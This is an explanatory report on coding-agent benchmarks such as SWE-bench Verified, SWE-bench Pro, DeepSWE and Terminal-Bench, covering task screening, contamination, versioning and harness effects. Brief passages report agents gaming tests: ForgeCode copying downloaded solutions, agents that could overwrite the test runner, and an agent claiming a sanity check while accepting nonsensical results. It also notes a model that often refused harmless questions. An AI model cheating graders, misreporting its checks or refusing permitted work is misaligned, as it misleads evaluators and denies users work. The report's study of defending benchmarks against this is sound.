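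To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience and gave each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks to three of them. They rated, from 0 to 3, how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any one reviewer gave it 2 or more on either measure. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the process excluded 68.3% in all. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, from the roughly 540 that remained. It included as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random.

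GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original benchmark with its best open-source harness, and it solved 33.2% of Verified. To check whether the new set was simply easier, OpenAI compared scores on tasks that the reviewers expected to take equally long. Scores also rose within these groups, as they should if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks. But scores would also rise if the reviewers had removed tasks that were possible but hard to interpret. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the reviewers estimated times as if nothing were wrong with the task.

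Scores then climbed quickly. The best result was 74.9% in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI put it at 80.9% in February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark that month because an audit had found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. The testing firm Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. In Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified table of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, all in mini-SWE-agent. The first and third scores differ by only four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The costs differ far more, at $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5 and $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

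In 2025, Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. That still seems about right, allowing for some memorised solutions. But buyers can no longer use the benchmark to tell which of the leading models is better.

### What the successors change

Several newer benchmarks keep the basic idea of Verified and alter the part that their makers thought had worn out.

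| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 | Python | (the original) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | Python | Developers screened the tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865, of which 731 public | 41 | Mainly Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript | Larger changes, some private code |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 | Nine | Languages other than Python |
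| SWE-bench-Live | 1,565 in June 2025 | 164 | Python at first | Recent issues, automatic set-up |
| SWE-rebench | 57 in the February 2026 round | 46 | Not fixed | New tasks each round |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | Five | New tasks that no project has ever solved |

Of SWE-bench's successors, SWE-bench Multilingual changes the least. Its tasks also come from merged pull requests, but in languages such as Java, Rust and Go. SWE-bench's *Multilingual leaderboard* has 42 to 44 tasks for most languages, 30 for C and 12 for C++, so a model could fail every C++ task and still score 96%. The new languages did not keep scores low for long. In November 2026 Anthropic reported an average of 96.6% over five trials for Claude Fable 5.2, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*. The SWE-bench team also maintains SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of 480 tasks whose issues include visual elements.

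### SWE-bench Pro: larger changes

In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum of ten, and its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. It also limits how many tasks can come from any one project, so that a model can't do well mainly by knowing Django.

Deng and colleagues used two kinds of code to make contamination less likely. The public set of 731 tasks and a held-out set of 858 come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The team expected AI companies to avoid training on such code, but the licences are only a legal deterrent, and anyone can still download the code. The other 276 tasks are better protected because they come from private repositories that the team bought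 from startups.

Large changes are harder to grade because there are more ways to write them, and the hidden tests may accept only one. Staff therefore rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the tests. If the tests call new functions or classes, the agent also gets their names. One task is to make Open Library, a catalogue of books, look up missing details in Google Books. The requirements give the exact label for the new source, list ten fields to fill in, and say that if Google returns more than one book for a book number, the program must log a warning and skip it.

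Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions. Some of it may also come from agents misunderstanding what the project wanted, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Either way, a SWE-bench Pro score obtained with the additions measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification.

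According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this rise probably comes from more generous test conditions. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort in runs that Deng and colleagues capped at $2. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that cap and 41.8% without it, so removing the cap added about 16 points with the same model.

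Scores from the middle of the period are easier to compare when they come from a single harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.5% for GPT-5.4, all in Terminus 2. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after judging about 30% of Pro's tasks to be broken.

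Models scored lower on the startups' code, where Claude Opus 4.1 led with 17.8% and GPT-5 scored 15.7%. The private code may simply be harder to work with, so the lower scores don't prove that models had memorised the public projects.

### Tasks newer than the model

Another way to avoid contamination is to use issues that didn't exist when the model was trained. Jimenez and colleagues had expected to do this, since their script can collect new pull requests at any time. The obstacle was setting up the software, because each old version of a project needs particular versions of other packages, and working out which ones is tedious. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that this step alone took more than 200 hours for one similar dataset.

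Zhang and colleagues used an agent to set up the environment for each task. The agent reads the project's instructions, picks a starting container, installs what seems necessary and runs the tests, continuing until they pass or it reaches a limit. Installers often fetch the latest version of each package, which may not work with old code, so the team hid every version released after the date of the task. They then ran each task's tests several times and discarded any task with inconsistent results.

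The result was SWE-bench-Live, with 1,319 tasks based on issues from January 2024 onwards. The team planned monthly additions, and the benchmark grew to 1,565 tasks in June 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the same agent and model combinations did worse on it than on SWE-bench, and suggested that models had become too closely fitted to the older tasks. That is plausible, but the new tasks also come from different projects, which could explain the lower scores too. Because the process is automatic, no developer checks that the tests are fair. OpenAI's reviewers rejected two-thirds of the tasks they checked from a very similar process.

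*SWE-rebench* (2025) also collects tasks automatically, but its team runs all the models itself, using the same simple harness and prompts for each. This makes scores within a round easy to compare. Scores from different rounds are harder to compare because the tasks change. According to AI-Radar (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of 48 new tasks in the January 2026 round and 65.3% of 57 new tasks in the February round.

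The model was the same both times, but the tasks and rules had changed. AI Productivity reports that the February round dropped an 80-step limit and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt. With about 50 tasks, chance variation in which issues are included can also add a standard error of up to 7 points to each score. Tracking progress over time would require running the old and new models on the same round. But that brings contamination back, because tasks from January 2026 are no longer new to a model trained that summer.

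### DeepSWE: new work in existing projects

DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. According to the DeepSWE leaderboard page, people wrote the tasks from scratch instead of adapting them from existing commits or pull requests. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation describes the tasks as "drawn from active open-source repositories", but only the repositories come from the open-source projects. As Epoch AI notes, nobody has submitted the solutions to the projects, so they shouldn't turn up in training data by that route.

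Without a pull request, a task has no ready-made tests, so Datacurve writes a grader for each one. The grader checks what the program does and accepts any implementation that behaves correctly, even if its code differs from the reference solution. An outside check, *Auditing DeepSWE*, found that four of the 113 reference solutions fail their own graders.

The tasks are large. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog* reports that the median reference solution adds 612 lines, several times the average for SWE-bench Pro, and that a typical task has 38 tests. The instructions are fairly detailed, with a median length of 273 words.

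These tasks separate models that Verified can't. On one version of the DeepSWE leaderboard, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 8% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 10%. An August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% on Verified, also in mini-SWE-agent. The two DeepSeek entries may be different releases, but an update is unlikely to account for most of a gap that wide. Memorisation and the size of the tasks may each explain part of it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page lists the benchmark as not saturated. According to AI Engineer (2026), DeepSWE has also replaced a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks in the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index.

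Datacurve gave up some realism to get this. Every SWE-bench task comes from a change that a user wanted and a maintainer accepted in some version, while a DeepSWE task rests only on its writer's judgement that the feature would make sense in that project. Writing tasks also takes longer than collecting them, which is probably why DeepSWE has only 113.

### What past changes can and can't test

Benchmarks made from past code changes work best for testing whether an agent can find a fault in a large body of code and repair it without breaking anything. The faults and the untidy code come from real projects, and the old tests catch careless edits. Bug fixes make up 87% of SWE-bench Verified, according to an analysis by Amazon that Brand and Denain cite, and OpenAI's reviewers expected about 90% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Those estimates may be too low. When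 the research group METR had engineers try four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

However, a model is more familiar with the code than a new employee would be. Almost half of Verified comes from Django, and half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, so a model has probably read later versions of the same files. The private part of SWE-bench Pro is a better test of what an agent would do in a company's own repository.

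The selection rules also exclude a good deal of ordinary work. A pull request without tests never becomes a task, which rules out most documentation changes and many speed improvements. Few unclear requests remain either. SWE-bench Verified excludes any that a reviewer thought seriously unclear, and in SWE-bench Pro a person has already turned the request into a list of requirements, a step that often takes up much of a developer's time.

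Agents also get little chance to design anything. SWE-bench leaves out tasks whose tests depend on new names, and SWE-bench Pro supplies the names, so someone else has already decided how the new code should fit together. Agents can't ask questions either. A developer working on the scikit-learn issue could have asked the maintainers whether to repair the `copy` setting or retire it. The agent has to guess, and the test accepts only one of the answers.

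Finally, the score doesn't measure how easy the code will be to work on later. In a task from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, a setting accepted `True` and `False` but rejected 1 and 0. Claude 2 added 1 and 0 to the accepted values. The maintainers simplified the condition and also deleted an old check, which a comment had marked for removal after a change that had since been made. Claude 2 left that check in place. Both patches score 1, though only the maintainers' version makes the file easier to work on.

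## Writing test tasks by hand: Terminal-Bench

A benchmark made from pull requests can only include work that somebody has already done, tested and merged. To test an agent on configuring a server or recovering a damaged database, someone usually has to write the task by hand. Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, is the best-known collection of such tasks. Each task starts from a container rather than a repository, and the person writing the task adds whatever it needs to the container.

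The agent works through the command line. The Terminal-Bench team, which released the first version in May 2025, chose the terminal partly because language models handle text best and partly because a terminal is easy to confine to a container.

### The parts of a task

Pi and colleagues describe a task as a folder with four main parts. A plain-language instruction states the goal. A Dockerfile, which lists the steps for building the container, sets up the software and data. A set of tests grades the result, and a reference solution, called the oracle in Terminal-Bench, shows one way to pass them. Each task also has a time limit.

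One of the original 80 tasks comes from experimental physics. The agent gets a file with a Raman spectrum, a record of how strongly a material scatters light at different wavelengths, and has to fit two known peaks. That means finding the position, width and height of a curve that matches each peak. Scientists usually give the positions as wavenumbers, in cm⁻¹, but this file gives wavelengths in nanometres. The conversion is

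wavenumber = 10⁷ / wavelength,

so 1,500 cm⁻¹ corresponds to about 6,667 nm.

When the team ran this task in Terminus, the forerunner of Terminus 2, the agent missed the change of units and looked for the peaks at their usual wavenumbers on an axis marked in nanometres. The fitting program ran without an error, but its results included negative heights and enormous widths. The agent announced a sanity check and accepted the results anyway. Tests that cover only the final numbers are enough to catch this mistake, whatever the agent reports about its work.

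A year later, Romero Calvo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, report similar failures on much harder tasks. Agents carried out a method well but often chose it because it was convenient, without thinking through the physics or the rules of the field. Some derived a correct solution and then dropped it for a simpler one that fitted the data slightly worse. The writers describe these patterns but do not count how often they occurred. They work for Scale AI, which supplied more of the 3.0 tasks than any other organisation.

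### Grading the result, not the route

Like SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench grades only the end result of the agent's work. In another early task, GPT-4.1 had to build the Linux kernel from source. It installed nano, an interactive text editor, got stuck in it and gave up. The task didn't require nano, and an agent that made its edits with ordinary shell commands could have earned the same score as one that used nano well.

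This freedom matters because agents rarely work the way people do. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu et al., 2026) built tasks from developers' recordings of their own terminal sessions. Agents often reached the right result by another route, and the median overlap between their commands and the developer's was 21.4%. A grader that required the developer's commands would have rejected a lot of correct work.

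It also lets Terminal-Bench cover far more than bug repair, since the result can be anything a program can check. In version 2.0, only 31 of the 89 tasks are labeled "software engineering" or "debugging". The task list in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) is even more varied, with tasks such as `memcached-backdoor`, `medical-claims-processing`, `freecad-impeller` and `music-harmony`. Agents submit database snapshots, formal proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores as well as code.

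This breadth has a drawback for someone who wants to measure coding. An agent that writes excellent software can still lose points on the newer versions because it knows little about medical billing. As with SWE-bench, the score also doesn't measure how well the software is designed.

### Six versions in eighteen months

Terminal-Bench changes often, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. The dates and task counts up to 4.0 come from *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a results page by Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes tasks to the benchmark.

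| Version | Released | Tasks | Main reason for the new version | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | (the first release) | Over 50% |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Rising scores and unreliable tasks | 84.7% |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks | 87.4% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | Harder work in more fields | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | More time and computing power, eight tasks removed | 64.8% |
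| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | Better graders | 71.2% |

According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025), agents had passed 50% on the first version by November 2025. Some of its tasks were also faulty. A few were impossible however skilled the agent, and others set arbitrary thresholds. Merrill and Shaw explain that a solution to the `download-youtube` task could work one day and fail the next, because the task depended on a website that kept changing its defences against bots.

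Version 2.0 removed these tasks and some trivial ones. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) presents 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and comprehensive tests. Agents had solved 20–30% of them during development, according to Snorkel AI's notes to an interview with Shaw. The best agents in the paper scored under 65%, but later entries reached 84.7%.

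Six months after the launch, the team had to repair 28 of the 89 tasks. People and language models had checked the tasks beforehand, and Snorkel AI wrote at the launch that every one was reproducible, properly specified and solvable. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine tasks relied on outside software or data that had since changed, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. In other tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, `query-optimize` asked for a query in PostgreSQL, but its tests expected output from Spark SQL, a different database system. Several tasks that no agent had solved proved solvable after the repairs.

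These faults affected the scores more than the ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points from 2.0 to 2.1, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958. A buyer choosing between agents on 2.0 would therefore usually have made the same choice on 2.1, but a safety team using 2.0 could have underestimated an agent's score by as much as 12 points.

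By September 2026, the repaired version, 2.1, could no longer separate the best agents. The top four entries on Harbor's official 2.1 leaderboard scored between 86.7% and 87.4%, well within one another's margins of error. Version 3.0 widened the differences between agents again. According to the Terminal-Bench team, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on 2.1 and 33.8% on 3.0, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% and 21.1%. The gap between them grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. When 3.0 was released, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score on it, 34.4%.

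Some of those low scores came from tight limits, though, as agents on 3.0 sometimes ran out of time or memory. Buchanan and colleagues had already found that moving OpenAI's models from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 cut accuracy on 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, but that allowing more time for each task closed the gap. After an experiment with spare machine resources, the Terminal-Bench team gave every task in 4.0 a limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. It also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, of which two had become too easy, two caused models to refuse, two had public solutions and two had faults that the team couldn't resolve.

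The changes didn't help all models equally. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly level on 3.0, at 33.8% and 34.4%, but on 4.0 Fable 5 rose to 44.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol only to 37.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. Removing tasks that models refused may have helped Fable 5 in particular, since it had often refused harmless questions on SWE Atlas.

Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with improved graders. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists results for 4.1 alongside its older data. An entry called Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both with 65.8%. Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on 4.0, so the new graders barely changed its result.

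Who runs the test seems to matter more. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* reports 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on version 4.0, while Snorkel AI lists 60.9%. The difference is about four tasks, enough to move the model from third place in one table to first in the other.

### A checking procedure to copy

The Terminal-Bench team responded to the faults in 2.0 by checking tasks much as software companies check code. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* sets out the general method, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the reviewers, describes how it worked in practice. Reviewers first approve a short proposal, so that nobody spends weeks building an unsuitable task. The finished task then goes through these checks:

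| Check | Required result | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic inspection of the files | Correct structure, and a grader that downloads nothing when it runs | Tests that could change or break later |
| Automated review against 35 criteria | A reader could work out the tests from the instruction alone | Hidden requirements, or work that is tedious but not hard |
| Run of the reference solution | Full marks | An impossible task, or tests that reject correct work |
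| Run of an agent that does nothing | No marks | Tests that pass on the starting state |
| Runs of strong agents | Any failures come from a lack of ability | Unclear instructions, a broken environment or too little time |
| Run of an agent told to cheat | The agent fails | Tests it can read or edit, or results it can fake |
| Review by an expert in the field | The task is realistic and the grading is right | Wrong answers, or details that no practitioner would accept |

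The inspections and the two simplest runs are easy enough to repeat whenever someone edits the task, but they miss some serious faults. One person often writes both the reference solution and the tests, so the solution can pass even when the instruction asks for something else. If whoever wrote `query-optimize` had Spark SQL in mind throughout, the two runs would still have given the expected results, with full marks for the reference solution and none for doing nothing.

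Strong agents are more likely to expose a mismatch like that because they have only the instruction to work from. If every agent fails, the task may be hard or unfair, and the score is the same either way, so reviewers read the trajectories to tell which. Snorkel AI reports that when no agent could solve a task, the usual fix was to make the instruction and the tests agree, not to make the task easier.

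The cheating run is meant to catch the opposite fault, tests that accept bad work. The team tells an agent to get full marks by any means, and if it succeeds, the task's author has to close the loophole, often by rewriting the grader to check the final state instead of the method. Another check that would work well here comes from Chu and colleagues, who delete parts of the reference solution, run what remains and require at least one test to fail. This would catch a grader that gives an idle agent no marks but accepts a half-finished job.

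Since 3.0, the tests have also run in their own container. When the agent stops, Harbor copies the files the task requires to a second container, which holds the grader. Without this separation, an agent with full control of its machine could replace the program that runs the tests with one that always reports success. The grader also checks saved files instead of a live machine, and the team can keep those files for later.

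Even the full procedure missed some faults. Justin Bauer, the Snorkel AI reviewer, rechecked the released set to see whether agents or people could solve the hardest tasks. Most were solvable, but in a few the tests required something the instruction didn't ask for, or the time limit was too short for the reference solution. Bauer also ran tasks both in parallel and one after another, which revealed failures that a single clean run would not have shown. Anyone copying the method should plan for a second review like this, because some problems appear only after many agents have attempted the whole set.

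All this checking takes a lot of work, as a sister project, Terminal-Bench-Science, shows. It collects tasks from working researchers in fields from neuroscience to geology. Its organisers received 920 proposals and approved 464. Contributors submitted 386 finished tasks, and only 70 passed the reviews for scientific validity, technical construction and overall quality.

### When to run the agents again

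Changing a benchmark would normally mean repeating every attempt. Running agents is the expensive part of testing, so the team now uses version numbers to distinguish changes that affect the agent from those that affect only the grader.

A version number has three parts, as in 4.1.0. If the team changes anything that affects the agent's run, such as the instruction, the data, the tools or the time limit, it raises the first number and has to run the agents again. If it changes only the grader, for example by relaxing a test that was too strict, it raises the second number and grades the saved files again. If it only corrects the documentation, it raises the third number and keeps the old results.

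Regrading is sound because the agent worked without seeing the tests, so a different grader could have changed only its score. Regrading requires the separate container, because without it there would be no complete set of saved files to grade.

Each task has its own version number, and the benchmark's version number follows the largest change to any task. An update that alters the instructions for three tasks therefore requires new attempts at only those three. Version 4.0 changed the time limit for every task, so it required a full rerun. Version 4.1 kept the same tasks but changed the graders, which fits the rule for regrading.

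The rule is newer than some of the versions. Version 2.1 is numbered as a minor update to 2.0, but it rewrote instructions and changed resources, which would now require a change to the first number. Scores from the two should not appear in the same table. Shaw advises model developers to give the exact version with any score they publish. A score labeled only "Terminal-Bench" is almost meaningless, since the same model can score 84% on one version and 34% on another.

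### Allowing internet access

Terminal-Bench lets agents use the internet. The team reasons that agents show their abilities best with all their tools, and that a real developer would look up an error message or download a package. Cutting the connection would also rule out many realistic tasks.

The internet connection has caused two problems. Websites and software packages change, which broke the YouTube task and nine of the tasks in 2.0. And because the tasks are public, agents can find solutions to them. The Terminal-Bench team's update on the 2.0 leaderboard describes how ForgeCode, a competing agent, downloaded a solution in several attempts and copied it into its notes before starting work. The team later changed those scores to 0.

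The team now requires the trajectory of every passing attempt and, like Artificial Analysis, has a second AI system check it for copied answers. In version 3.0, the team also tells agents not to search for solutions to the task. It calls this instruction "surprisingly effective" but gives no figures in its announcement.

Open internet access makes a public benchmark's tasks more realistic, but the score then depends on how well someone reads the trajectories. A company with private tasks can have the same realism at much less risk, because the solutions aren't online. It still has to deal with changing websites, and the simplest precaution is to put everything the task needs inside the container.

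### Hard by selection

Contributors to Terminal-Bench 3.0 were looking for tasks that models would fail. The call for contributions set a target score of at most 30% for the best models at release. Each task also had to be work that someone would pay a person to do, but tasks that were easy for current agents were excluded even if they met this condition.

This kind of selection makes the score a poor guide to how much work an agent can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs and its agent can do 800 of them. Someone builds a benchmark from the 200 jobs it can't do and 50 that it can, so the agent scores 20%. A new agent can do everything the old one could, plus half of the 200 difficult jobs. The share of the company's jobs that an agent can do rises from 80% to 90%, while the benchmark score rises from 20% to 60%.

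The numbers are invented, but real scores have climbed in a similar way. On Terminal-Bench-Science, whose reviewers also rejected tasks that current systems solved easily, Claude Opus 5 had the best score at release, 30.0%. Snorkel AI now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%. These scores show that the newer model can do many specific tasks that earlier models failed, which is useful when comparing models. They don't show that agents could do 30% of scientific computing in the summer of 2026 and more than twice as much a few months later.

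Chu and colleagues make the stronger objection that experts who try to make tasks difficult tend to write adversarial puzzles that don't resemble everyday work. For their own benchmark, TerminalWorld, they used language models to turn 80,870 public recordings of terminal sessions into 1,530 tasks with instructions, containers and tests. Ninety-one percent of the commands in these tasks never appear in Terminal-Bench. Agents' scores on 200 tasks that the team checked by hand had a correlation of only 0.20 with their Terminal-Bench scores.

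That is weak evidence either way about a link. The comparison used eight leading models, and correlations tend to shrink when the models in a sample are about equally good. TerminalWorld also isn't a representative sample of work. Most of its recordings are prepared demonstrations, and the team removed any that used an interactive text editor.

The everyday tasks also weren't easier for the agents. The best score on the hand-checked set was 62.5%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both in the study, had each scored above 80% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in at least one harness. Some of the gap could come from tests that a language model wrote. But if Terminal-Bench consisted of puzzles far harder than ordinary work, agents that did well on it should have done at least as well on the everyday tasks.

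A company that wanted to estimate how much of its work an agent can do would have to draw tasks at random from that work before finding out which ones agents fail. It could still apply Terminal-Bench's checks to each task, as long as it kept the easy tasks.

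## Running an agent on a benchmark and reading the score

Testers must decide how the agent will work on the tasks. These decisions all affect the score, so two careful testers can run the same model on the same tasks and get results several points apart.

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the company that served it |
| Harness | Name, version, prompt, tools and any unusual settings |
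| Reasoning effort | The setting, since many models offer several |
| Time | The limit per task, whether the agent knows it, and what happens to unfinished work |
| Memory and processing power | The guaranteed amount, and the amount at which the system stops the container |
| Network access | Open, blocked or limited to certain sites |
| Attempts | The number per task, and which failures the tester repeats |
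| Budget | Any limit on tokens or money per attempt |

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to reject entries that don't specify the model, the harness version, the benchmark version and a fingerprint of the environment. Epoch AI's notes on its SWE-bench Verified runs also give the prompt, the tools and the token limits (2 million uncached and 20 million cached). An agent that exceeds either limit must submit whatever it has. The notes also list every change to the setup. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, the environments and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly. Anyone who compared a January score with a March score would have mistaken the effect of these upgrades for an improvement in the models.

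A model's score can depend on which company serves it, which is easy to overlook. Epoch AI ran several open models on a multiple-choice test through different providers, and the scores varied by provider. Some providers cut replies short, and others returned errors that counted as wrong answers. One provider never received the reasoning-effort setting, so a model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI found that such faults affected newer models more, and those are the models people most want to test.

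Testers also need a rule for attempts that don't finish. Artificial Analysis gives zero to attempts that end in an error, timeout or refusal, though it first repeats an attempt up to ten times if the provider blocked it on safety grounds. Some agents pass a refused task to another model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis scores the result as usual, so a score under one model's name can include another model's work. Giving zero for timeouts is also debatable. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) examined 81 runs that had hit the time limit and found that 22 had already produced a passing patch.

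### How much memory the agent gets

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores from running Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but stopped it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated such spikes.

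To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark in six configurations, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one.

Raising resources from the strict limit to three times the recommended amount cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the extra resources let the agent solve tasks that it otherwise couldn't.

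The task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing many Python data-analysis packages. This works with generous memory limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Tight limits therefore favour agents that work economically, while agents that make good use of heavy tools benefit from generous ones. A company testing agents for its own use should set the limits to match the machines the agents will run on.

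Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points, measured on 227 tasks with ten attempts at each. That makes sense, because fixing a bug in a Python library rarely needs much memory.

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the stopping point separately, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough not to change the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a stopping point of three times the recommended amount met both conditions, but other benchmarks will need their own figure. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it comes mostly from one benchmark and one company's models, and it covers only differences in equipment, not the additional error from chance.

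### The same model in different harnesses

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in five harnesses, though provider problems made two of the 30 pairings unavailable. Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks starts from a written proposal for a substantial change to a large project such as Python or Kubernetes. The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the developers' own implementations changed about 5,500 lines on average. Each agent had one attempt per task. The table gives the results for two of the models, including the share of proposal sections for which every test passed.

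| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Sections completed | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 14% | 26.3% | 58 | $15.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 14% | 20.5% | 186 | $43.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Pi | 13% | 21.0% | 186 | $39.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 10% | 16.2% | 78 | $18.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mini-SWE-agent | 5% | 9.1% | 44 | $9.30 |
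| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 5% | 8.3% | 83 | $5.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3% | 13.6% | 25 | $11.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pi | 3% | 7.1% | 18 | $4.40 |

With Opus 5, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent solved the same number of tasks, but mini-SWE-agent took three times as long and cost 2.8 times as much. OpenCode solved four fewer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The model mattered more than the harness. For the four models that ran in every harness, the share of completed sections varied about 2.6 times as much between models as between harnesses. Opus 5, the best model in every harness that could run it, wasn't one of the four, so including it would probably have made the difference larger.

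GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% result in OpenCode is a poor guide to what either the model or the harness can do. On 49 of the 100 tasks, the run left nothing to analyse, mostly because it timed out before submitting. In the other three harnesses, this happened on two tasks at most. The model and OpenCode were evidently working badly together.

The instructions had a larger effect than the harness. Peng and colleagues added a list of files and interfaces, taken from the reference solution, to each proposal. Opus 5 in Claude Code then solved 34% of the tasks instead of 14%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 25% instead of 3%.

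Artificial Analysis also compares harnesses, using its Coding Agent Index. The current version, 2.1, averages an agent's scores on 132 repository changes from FrontierCode-AA 2.0, the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.1, and 124 questions from SWE Atlas. Each agent gets three attempts at every task. Because the three parts have equal weight, one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as one FrontierCode task.

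Artificial Analysis keeps the model fixed when it compares harnesses. In July 2026, its *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* compared Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode, all running Claude Opus 4.7. The current comparisons use GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna at maximum reasoning effort, with each harness on its default or published settings.

Other pages on the same site are easy to misread as harness comparisons. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLI vs. Opencode* gave Cursor CLI with GPT-5.5 a score of 62 and OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 65, so the 3-point gap could come from the models, the harnesses or both. By August, Cursor CLI's score with the same model and reasoning effort had dropped to 47 in Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLIとOpencode*. Its DeepSWE score was still 37%, and its Terminal-Bench score had risen slightly on a newer version of the benchmark. The drop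 came from the SWE Atlas questions, where its score fell from 75% to 28% after Artificial Analysis stopped giving credit for partly correct answers. Index scores, like Terminal-Bench scores, need a version number, because the index went through eight versions between May and November 2026.

Smaller experiments also suggest that the choice between working harnesses affects token use more than pass rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

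The harness sometimes has a larger effect on success, usually when something about it hinders the model. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% higher in Codex than with the plain command line of Terminus 2, while GPT-5.4 scored only 4% higher. Newer models may depend less on familiar tools, though two models are not enough to establish a trend.

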